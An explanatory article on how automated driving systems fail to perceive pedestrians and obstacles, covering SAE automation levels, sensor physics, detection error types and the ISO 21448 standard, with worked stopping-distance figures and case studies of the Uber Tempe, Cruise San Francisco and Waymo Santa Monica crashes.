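# Perception and detection failures in automated driving systems

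## What must an automated vehicle perceive, and what counts as a perception failure?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking that a person would otherwise do. To do this, the software must determine where the lane runs, what colour the traffic light shows, which nearby shapes are cars, cyclists or people, and how each of them is moving. Perception is the process of estimating these things from sensor data. The software repeats it many times a second, and some of the estimates are wrong.

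How much a wrong estimate matters depends on whether a person is supposed to be watching the road too.

### Levels of automation

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. Driving here includes steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

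| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | No system to restrict |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Software does one, the human the other | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Software | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Software | Software | A person ready to take over | Restricted |
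| 4 | High driving automation | Software | Software | Software | Restricted |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Software | Software | Software | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

If equipment breaks or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was built for, a person or the system must take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop. This response is called fallback. A system at Level 3, 4 or 5 is an automated driving system (ADS), and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is normally a Level 4 ADS. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but people often use it for Level 2 systems too, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

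The operating conditions in the last column make up the operational design domain (ODD), which can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle confined to a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Conditions can also change mid-journey. A Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines may get through a short stretch of worn paint by relying on its map or the car ahead, but if the lines remain missing, it has to return control to the driver. An ADS therefore has to perceive weather and road conditions as well as traffic, or it will not recognise that it is leaving its ODD.

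The distinction between Levels 2 and 3 is important for perception. SAE International notes that a Level 2 system cannot recognise some events, and it makes the driver responsible for catching them. SAE does not call a temporary lapse a "system failure" if it results from the design limits of a Level 2 system. When a driverless car misses the same object, there is no driver to catch the error.

Evidence about Level 2 systems cannot simply be applied to driverless vehicles, because a Level 2 crash record reflects both the software and the driver. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian the software missed, the miss usually doesn't appear in the crash figures, and when a crash does happen, the driver has typically failed too. Level 2 crash counts can therefore understate how often the software misses things, and they show little about how a system built to work alone would perform. The sensors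 often differ, and so do the roads where the systems are used. Engineers design Level 3 and Level 4 systems to refuse to operate outside their ODD, while at Level 2 the driver decides when the system is appropriate. The physics of the sensors and probably the kinds of mistake neural networks make are the same for both, but failure rates from Level 2 cannot be applied to driverless vehicles.

A vehicle's automation level reflects what its manufacturer intended. According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish the level, and a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Some of the evidence on ADS failures therefore comes from cars with a person behind the wheel.

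When a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, a distant human can give it information or advice. This is called remote assistance, and the vehicle still does the driving. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human steers and brakes in real time, and SAE does not count this as automation.

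A remote human assistant can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from an ongoing US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, describes an empty Waymo vehicle that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Its system sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, a trade-press article on industry guidance, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, warned of a different danger, that a vehicle may be "driving confused without realizing it" and never call for help.

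### What the sensors measure

Automated vehicles sense their surroundings mainly with cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records brightness and colour in fine detail, so it is well suited to reading traffic lights and signs. It does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from apparent size, movement between frames or differences between the images from two lenses. Darkness, low sun and dirt on the lens degrade the picture.

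Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 100 metres away arrives after about two-thirds of a microsecond. Thousands of echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points, day or night. Fog, snow and spray scatter the pulses, and the points get sparser with distance, so only a handful land on a person far away.

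Radar does the same with radio waves, and the shift in their frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. Fog and rain interfere with radio waves less than with light. But radar's picture is coarse. A person reflects radio waves more weakly than a car does, and a stationary object can be hard to separate from the reflections of signs and barriers around it.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the sensors on the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The vehicle had one roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras. Each radar alternated between a 20-degree scan with a range of 180 metres and a 90-degree scan with a range of 65 metres. The cameras had no fixed range because what they could detect depended on an object's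 size and visibility. Developers disagree about whether a vehicle needs all three kinds of sensor or whether cameras alone are enough.

### One pedestrian, five stages

When a person stands at the kerb in the middle of a block, about to cross, the software in a conventional, modular system handles her in stages. The NTSB's description of the Uber car's design illustrates these stages.

The software first detects that something is there, for example from a few lidar points above the pavement or a patch of camera pixels that differs from the wall behind it. It then classifies the object by giving it a label. Uber's system had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and used "other" for anything it could not identify.

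Tracking links each observation of an object to earlier ones and estimates the object's heading and speed from its change in position. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which can be smaller than the error in the position estimate, so the software may need several observations to tell whether the person is stepping off the kerb or waiting.

Prediction then estimates where she will go. Uber's software combined an object's tracking history with a typical goal for its label. For example, the typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along it. The software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from her observed speed as long as it kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as static, and ignored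 them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Planning, the last stage, compares the predicted paths with the car's own and changes the car's speed or course if they cross.

Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so if the second stage labels a woman "other", by the fourth stage the system treats her as a fixed object beside the road.

### End-to-end systems

Many newer systems do not separate these stages. An end-to-end system is a neural network, or a set of networks trained together, that learns to plan the vehicle's motion from raw sensor data, with fewer hand-written rules in between. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, call the approach the "de-facto standard" of current automated driving. Several of them work for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and they tested their method on the company's in-house end-to-end model, so the paper is good evidence that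 Li Auto was developing such a system in 2025 but weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. Tesla has described Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as end-to-end since version 12, released in 2024, and the British developer Wayve has built its business on the approach. The term covers a range of designs, so a company's use of it does little to establish how its system works internally.

Some models that combine perception, prediction and planning in one framework still produce intermediate results that a person can inspect. Ma and colleagues also used two published research models of this kind, UniAD and VAD. They counted a case as a failure if the planned path brought the car within a set safety distance of another object, regardless of which stage was at fault. To find out why a path had gone wrong, they drew the model's detections, predictions and plan onto the video and had a second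 AI model, which interprets images and text, assign a cause. A network that outputs only a path would provide no detections to draw. An engineer could see that the car failed to yield to the woman at the kerb, but would have to work out by experiment whether the network had detected her.

### Kinds of perception error

No perception system reproduces the world exactly. The definitions in standard 21448 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) describe the scene that a vehicle or a human driver perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". Small errors are constant and mostly harmless. An error counts as a failure when it is large enough, or lasts long enough, to affect the driving.

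The plainest is the missed detection (a false negative): the woman is at the kerb and the system reports nothing. The detection rate is the share of real objects that a system does report,

detection rate = objects detected ÷ (objects detected + objects missed).

A false detection (a false positive) is the reverse of a miss. The system reports an object where there is none, which can make a car brake hard for a shadow. Detection software usually gives each candidate object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false detections but causes more misses, so a detection rate means little unless the number of false detections is reported with it.

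A detection can also be correct but too late. A car travelling at 45 mph and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 29 metres to stop, before any allowance for processing time. If the system first detects the woman at 25 metres, the car cannot stop before reaching her. At 25 mph it needs about 9 metres, so the same detection would come in time.

A system can also make errors about an object it has detected. It may misclassify a pedestrian as a signpost or as "other". It may misjudge her position, and an error of half a metre can be enough to confuse the pavement with the lane. It may also track her incorrectly, either by failing to link successive observations or by confusing her with someone walking the other way, which makes her estimated speed and heading unreliable even if each detection was correct.

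The remaining kind is a failure to detect that the sensors are impaired. Ice over a lens and an empty road can both produce an empty object list, and only a separate check of the sensors' condition, known as degradation detection, can tell them apart. SAE International gives an example of the intended response, which depends on the system detecting the fault. When a radar fault stops a Level 3 system from reliably detecting objects ahead, the system slows down, requests that the human take over and keeps driving for several seconds in the meantime.

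Prediction and planning errors occur after perception. If the system locates, labels and tracks the woman correctly but predicts that she will wait when she is about to walk, the error is in prediction. If it predicts that she will walk but does not slow down, the error is in planning.

People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a perception failure. SAE's definition of monitoring the road puts detection, recognition and classification in the same subtask as preparing a response. Uber's software stopped using an object's tracking history to predict its path whenever the object's label changed. The resulting bad forecast could be called a classification error, because the label was unstable, a tracking error, because the history was dropped, or a prediction error, because a new label is no reason to ignore where an object has been. NTSB faulted the system for failing both to classify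 the pedestrian and to predict her path, and Uber later changed both how the software combined sensor data and how it predicted movement. The Austin school bus case is hard to categorize for a different reason: the automated vehicle had stopped, and a person gave the wrong answer about the bus's signals.

The choice of category matters because engineers respond to a perception error by looking for better sensors or more training data, and to a planning error by examining the rules for braking.

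### Unsafe without a fault

When a car fails to detect someone, often nothing in it has broken. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, whether caused by hardware failures or software faults. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that remain when there is no such fault. It applies to Levels 1 to 5, and to remote assistance where that can create a hazard.

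An automated driving system can work as built and still be unsafe, because what was built falls short of what safe driving requires. ISO calls this shortfall a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, as when nobody provided for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. The shortfall can stay dormant for years until some circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, exposes it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, even though the sensor works and the program runs as written. Similarly, NTSB found that the Uber system had reported no sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash.

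An inadequate detector could be considered a design fault. ISO acknowledges this, but treats such insufficiencies separately because they need different remedies. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it. If the intended function is itself the problem, a spare computer running the same software will miss the same pedestrian. Engineers have to find the conditions in which the system fails, then improve it or restrict where it may drive. Testing under ISO 21448 is mainly a search for those conditions.

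At Level 2, more things must go wrong before anyone is harmed. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistance system with a camera that watches the driver. Someone can be hurt only if one condition misleads the system into steering wrongly, a second stops the camera from noticing inattention, and the driver is inattentive, all at the same time. A driverless car has no driver to catch the error, so an insufficiency in its perception can lead to harm without any human lapse inside the vehicle.

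The standard aims for the absence of "unreasonable risk", not for perfect perception. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable in the context. Developers have to turn that definition into a criterion they can test against. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, but it gives no value for X.

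## How does a detection error become a collision?

A perception error harms someone only if the vehicle acts on it before anything corrects it. At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres every second, so the correction has to come quickly. Nothing corrected the error in the Tempe crash, which is unusually well documented because Uber gave the NTSB the software's log of its detections, object labels and predicted paths.

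### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental ADS was driving a Volvo XC90 north at just under the 45 mph speed limit, while one human operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The road was dry and had working streetlights. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
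|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
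| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected her when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system kept detecting an object where she was until the crash. But it labelled the object incorrectly and kept changing the label, which led to a wrong forecast because of several design choices.

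Each time Uber's software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's tracking history. Without that history it could not measure the object's speed, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. The software changed the pedestrian's label several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, losing the record of her movement each time.

When a label lasted longer than one observation, the software made a different error by assuming that the pedestrian would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle typically does. It predicted that she would travel north in the next lane and pass safely beside the car. The label "bicycle" was nearly correct, but the forecast was wrong because she was walking the bicycle across the road. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving sideways.

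The label "other" came with no goal, and the software turned that admission of ignorance into a prediction that the object would not move.

Uber had also made no provision for jaywalking. Its software could predict a midblock crossing only for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman in Tempe as one. NTSB at one point blames the missing provision for both the wrong predictions and the wrong classifications. It is not obvious how the missing provision could cause a wrong classification, and elsewhere NTSB treats the failure to classify her as a separate limitation, which seems the better reading.

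Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers on this road. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they met people crossing midblock, and the company trained operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. But its software specification left out jaywalking. In ISO's terms, this omission is an insufficiency of specification, while the unstable labels are an insufficiency of performance.

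At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software finally placed the pedestrian partly in the car's lane. It still classified her as static, so it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, that path was blocked and the software detected an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or changing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. The software then held back its braking for one second, a pause called action suppression. During this time, it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually,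 rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The car had already been slowing slightly, but for a right turn at the next junction.

### Stopping distances

Ignoring delays, the distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was 1.2 seconds, or about 23 metres, from the collision. Stopping at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, so braking within that limit could not have prevented the collision, as the software had calculated. Tempe police judged that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. If the brakes had taken full effect instantly, this would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, 2 metres short of the pedestrian.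 But brakes need some time to take effect, and a car at that speed covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second.

Because of the limit on abrupt changes in braking, the car would have needed more than 27 metres to stop. When braking can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that was left. Allowing for this build-up, the stopping distance from 43.2 mph is about 40 metres. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which reduces the distance to about 30 metres.

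Braking that cannot prevent a collision can still make it less severe. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² over those 23 metres, it would have struck her at roughly 15 mph instead of 39. It would have struck her at about 34 mph with the slow build-up, and about 22 mph with the later limit. These calculations are idealised, but they show how much the outcome depended on settings unrelated to detecting her. The NTSB concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

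At first detection, by contrast, the car had 107 metres in which to stop. It needed about 28 metres at the system's braking limit, or 41 with the slow build-up. Gentle braking, at a steady 1.8 m/s², would have been enough. The software could have started braking as late as about two seconds before impact and still stopped the car within its own limits. A correct forecast at any point in the more than three seconds before that would have made the emergency rules irrelevant.

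A car can avoid hitting a pedestrian by slowing down, even if it doesn't stop. Volvo simulated how the XC90's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed, although Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course. Uber had switched the Volvo system off during automated driving. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

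### The operator

With the software's braking suppressed, the operator was the remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

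The software's design also mattered, because it left the last second for the operator to act and did not alert her when that second began. Uber had little reason to count on her attention. Research that the NTSB reviewed consistently shows that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse as the machine gets better. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The previous autumn, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, and its supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras that faced the operators.

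The system made the labelling, tracking and prediction errors without human involvement, so the Tempe crash is still good evidence of how a driverless car can fail, though not of how often such cars fail.

### Why the software waited

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber introduced the pause because it feared that its experimental software would report hazards that did not exist and make the car perform needless extreme manoeuvres. Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the Uber. NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms, but they make Uber's concern understandable.

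Waiting for a few more observations filters out false alarms, because a phantom obstacle often disappears in that time while a real one stays. But at 43 mph, the vehicle travels 19 metres for every second it waits.

Raising the confidence threshold has a similar drawback: it causes more missed detections. Suppose that over a long period a car meets 10 real hazards that call for hard braking, along with thousands of shadows, reflections and bits of litter that look a little like hazards. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

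| Confidence threshold | Real hazards detected | Real hazards missed | False alarms | Share of hard braking that is needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 2 | 20 | 71% |
| Medium | 9 | 1 | 100 | 92% |
| Low | 10 | 0 | 500 | 98% |

Even at the high threshold, most hard braking is unnecessary because real emergencies are so rare. Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches one more hazard but adds 80 false alarms, and lowering it from medium to low catches the last hazard but adds another 400. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop does. Stopping on an empty residential street is less dangerous than stopping on a motorway with a lorry close behind, so no single threshold suits both.

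Developers can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed objects. A better detector distinguishes people from shadows more reliably, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds. The car can also respond gradually to an uncertain detection. Easing off the accelerator causes little disruption, and it shortens the stopping distance if the object turns out to be a child. Uber's software did nearly the opposite in Tempe. It held the car's speed for several seconds while the object's identity was uncertain, by which time the only options left were an extreme manoeuvre or none.

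After the crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were driving on a one-mile test loop and never exceeded 25 mph. A needless stop is less dangerous at that speed, so the result doesn't establish what would happen at 45 mph.

### Needless braking in Teslas

Tesla owners have supplied far more evidence about false braking. This evidence concerns systems that a driver must supervise: Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, and a cruise control that only manages speed. Drivers complained of "phantom braking", in which their cars slowed sharply on open roads for no visible reason. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles and investigates defects, began investigating the complaints in February 2022. Its one-page opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), put the number of affected cars at about 416,000.

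By the end, the case covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), is dated 29 June 2026. The agency announced the closure on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). After removing duplicates, NHTSA had about 25,900 incident reports, most of them from Tesla's own files, and none involved a crash or an injury.

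In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. This ranges from mild braking (10 mph over three seconds is about 1.5 m/s²) to nearly an emergency stop (20 mph in one second is about 9 m/s²). Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA judged that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

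Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later became rare, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

The absence of crashes among so many reports is good evidence that this kind of braking seldom ends in a collision when a driver is ready to override it. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars, where nobody can press the accelerator. The fall in reports is also an uncertain measure of how much false braking declined, since NHTSA noticed that complaints rose and fell with publicity. The agency did not report whether the updates changed how often the cars missed real obstacles. Complaint counts don't show whether Tesla simply raised a threshold, which would be expected to increase misses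 somewhat, or improved the detector, which might not.

### San Francisco: losing a person after the impact

In Tempe, the perception errors came before the collision, but a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, made some of its worst errors after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from Exponent's review and a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The measurements that follow are Exponent's, as Koopman cites them. Koopman often criticizes the industry's safety practices, but the figures come from a firm that Cruise was paying.

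A woman entered a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and fled.

Cruise's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It had predicted that she would clear its lane before the car arrived, so the car accelerated towards the crosswalk while she was still in front of it, more than doubling its speed in 2.6 seconds. Koopman points out that California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. Then, 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car struck her, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the system did not account for that possibility.

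Two seconds before impact, the system lost track of her, then recognised her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 4.8 metres to stop. Exponent concluded that immediate braking would have avoided contact, even with the delay in the brakes. Instead, the car sped up slightly, commanded braking a quarter of a second before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

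Cruise's system finally braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead that it could not reliably identify, and its rule was to treat such space as if it might contain a vulnerable person. Uber's software lacked this rule and treated an unidentified object as fixed in place. Cruise's default was safer, but it took effect too late to prevent the impact.

The front wheel then ran over the woman and the car stopped with her underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's findings that the system was wrong about where she was, which part of the car had hit her and the car's own position. The system registered a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic after a side impact to reduce risk, so it set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her for some 20 feet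 at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone as far as 100 feet, but the system, which still had not recognised that anyone was there, stopped the car because her body was making a wheel slip.

The car's bodywork blocked the lidar's view of the ground next to it, and the software diagnosed the impact from object tracks that were already poor. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Remote assistants connected to the car within about five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over by then. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this, like Tempe, was a case of functional insufficiency.

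The law firm's report argues that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman agrees that this is narrowly true, but replies that a robotaxi will regularly meet dangers that other people create and has to respond reasonably to most of them. Some Cruise staff said it was unrealistic to expect the system to track a person through such an event.

That objection has some force for the initial impact, because the woman was in the lane for less than a second and Exponent said only that some drivers would have braked or swerved in time. It has much less force for the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The system did not need a precise track of the woman to stay where it was, because it had recently been tracking a pedestrian, had lost her and had just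 registered an impact.

After an impact, a false detection of someone underneath the car blocks a lane until a remote assistant has looked, whereas a missed detection may kill someone. The car should therefore need very little evidence to stay stationary, much less than it needs to brake hard on a motorway. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly over what the company had told regulators.

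### Santa Monica: a child behind stopped cars

A car can also hit someone whom its sensors had little chance to detect in time. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately.

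The Waymo, coming from the south, would have passed the Suburban before it reached the gap, so the Suburban probably hid her. She came from the Waymo's left and the impact was on its right, which suggests she was in the open for a moment before the impact. The NTSB has not published how long that was, when the system detected her or how fast the Waymo was going when it hit her.

If she was hidden until the last moment, better classification would not have helped much. In that case, the car's speed when passing a place where someone might be matters more. Suppose a child appears 5 metres ahead, the brakes take hold half a second later, and the car then slows at 7 m/s². These values are illustrative, not measurements from Santa Monica.

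| Approach speed (mph) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Speed on reaching the child (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | Stops in time |
| 15 | 6.6 | About 10 |
| 17 | 7.9 | About 14 |
| 25 | 14.5 | 25 |

At this range, increasing the approach speed from 15 to 17 mph increases the impact speed by about 4 mph. At 25 mph, the car reaches the child before the brakes take effect.

The Waymo was well below the 25 mph limit where the crash happened, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Even so, a careful driver expects children to step out from between cars outside a school at drop-off time, and the queue of stopped cars was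 in plain view. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January to examine whether the vehicle drove with appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The agency is also looking at how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted limits there and what it did after the impact.

No car could pass every parked vehicle slowly enough to stop for anyone who might emerge, because a child can step out one metre ahead. Developers have to decide how likely a hidden person is and slow the car accordingly. This resembles choosing a detection threshold, except that a false alarm means losing a few seconds by slowing for a gap with nobody in it. Outside a school at half past eight in the morning, that delay matters little and the chance of a hidden child is high, which is a good argument for going slower than 17 mph even where the sign allows 25.

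Waymo said it voluntarily contacted NHTSA on the day of the collision and would cooperate fully with investigators. NTSB's preliminary findings do not include a probable cause. To distinguish late detection from excessive speed, investigators will have to compare when the girl first came into the sensors' view with when the software first detected her.

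## What do perception systems miss, and why?

In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of what it had detected, while in Santa Monica stopped traffic probably hid the girl from the sensors. To study such failures under controlled conditions, researchers run detection software on thousands of street images in which people have marked the pedestrians, then calculate the miss rate, which is the share of marked pedestrians the software fails to detect. Almost all of this work uses publicly available detectors because companies do not release their own.

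### Rare objects and unusual poses

Detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Training reduces the network's total error over all the examples, so an object that appears in one image in 100,000 has almost no influence on the result. An object that is not on the list of labels is even harder to detect, because the network has no right answer to learn. The detector may give it the nearest available label or treat it as background. According to *2COOOL* (2025), which introduces a research workshop on unexpected road hazards, current systems detect cars and pedestrians well in familiar conditions but often struggle with obstacles outside their training labels.

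Driving more miles is a slow remedy because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out, each extra hour of fleet driving adds mostly common scenes. If a fleet meets some kind of scene once in 10,000 hours, it needs a million hours to collect 100 examples. Roadworks are a good example of a rare scene because they combine temporary signs, lane closures that contradict the map, and workers who direct traffic by hand. Smoke, floodwater and closed roads, all of which robotaxis have failed to handle, are also rare. Carmakers can send people out to film and label more examples of a particular failure, but Ma and colleagues say this often takes weeks and thousands of dollars per scenario.

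Pooling existing data is cheaper, but it still leaves too few examples of rare objects. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 driving data sets into roughly a million questions and answers about road scenes. Police officers and geese were still extremely rare, so the researchers had to look for more material elsewhere.

People who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes are also poorly represented. Few public data sets distinguish them from other pedestrians, according to *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a data set with nine categories of such people. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) reports that detectors often label wheelchair users as pedestrians or cyclists. Even when a detector finds the person, the wrong label can lead to a wrong forecast, as it did in Tempe. *Semantic-Drive* also describes conventional systems that avoid false detections by filtering out stationary objects that do not belong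 on a road. These systems may therefore ignore a skip in the lane. The paper gives no failure rates for either problem.

Much better measurements exist for body position. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a low confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5%. The detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking position. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away.

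Rarity cannot fully explain these gaps. Straight arms were three times as common as bent ones in the images, yet the detectors missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often. Among the three views, people facing away were the least common and the easiest to detect. The detectors were trained on other image collections, where the proportions may differ, but bent elbows probably did not outnumber straight ones there. Perhaps a bent arm or an open stride gives a person a more distinctive outline, while someone standing upright looks more like a post, but the experiment did not test this.

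### Small, distant and partly hidden objects

The height of an object in a camera image is

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance.

An object twice as far away covers a quarter as many camera pixels and returns roughly a quarter as many lidar points. In a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, which has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 56 pixels high at 50 metres and 28 at 100 metres. A child 1.2 metres tall is about 40 pixels high at 50 metres and 20 at 100 metres. Thin objects disappear at shorter distances. At 50 metres, a chain 2 centimetres thick covers about two-thirds of a pixel, so the camera blends it with the background. Lidar beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 17 centimetres apart at that distance, and a narrow pole can fall between them.

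Public tests often leave out the most distant pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted only people more than 60 pixels high, which in the camera above means an adult within about 47 metres. A car travelling at 65 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop. The test therefore cannot show whether a detector would find a pedestrian in time on a fast road.

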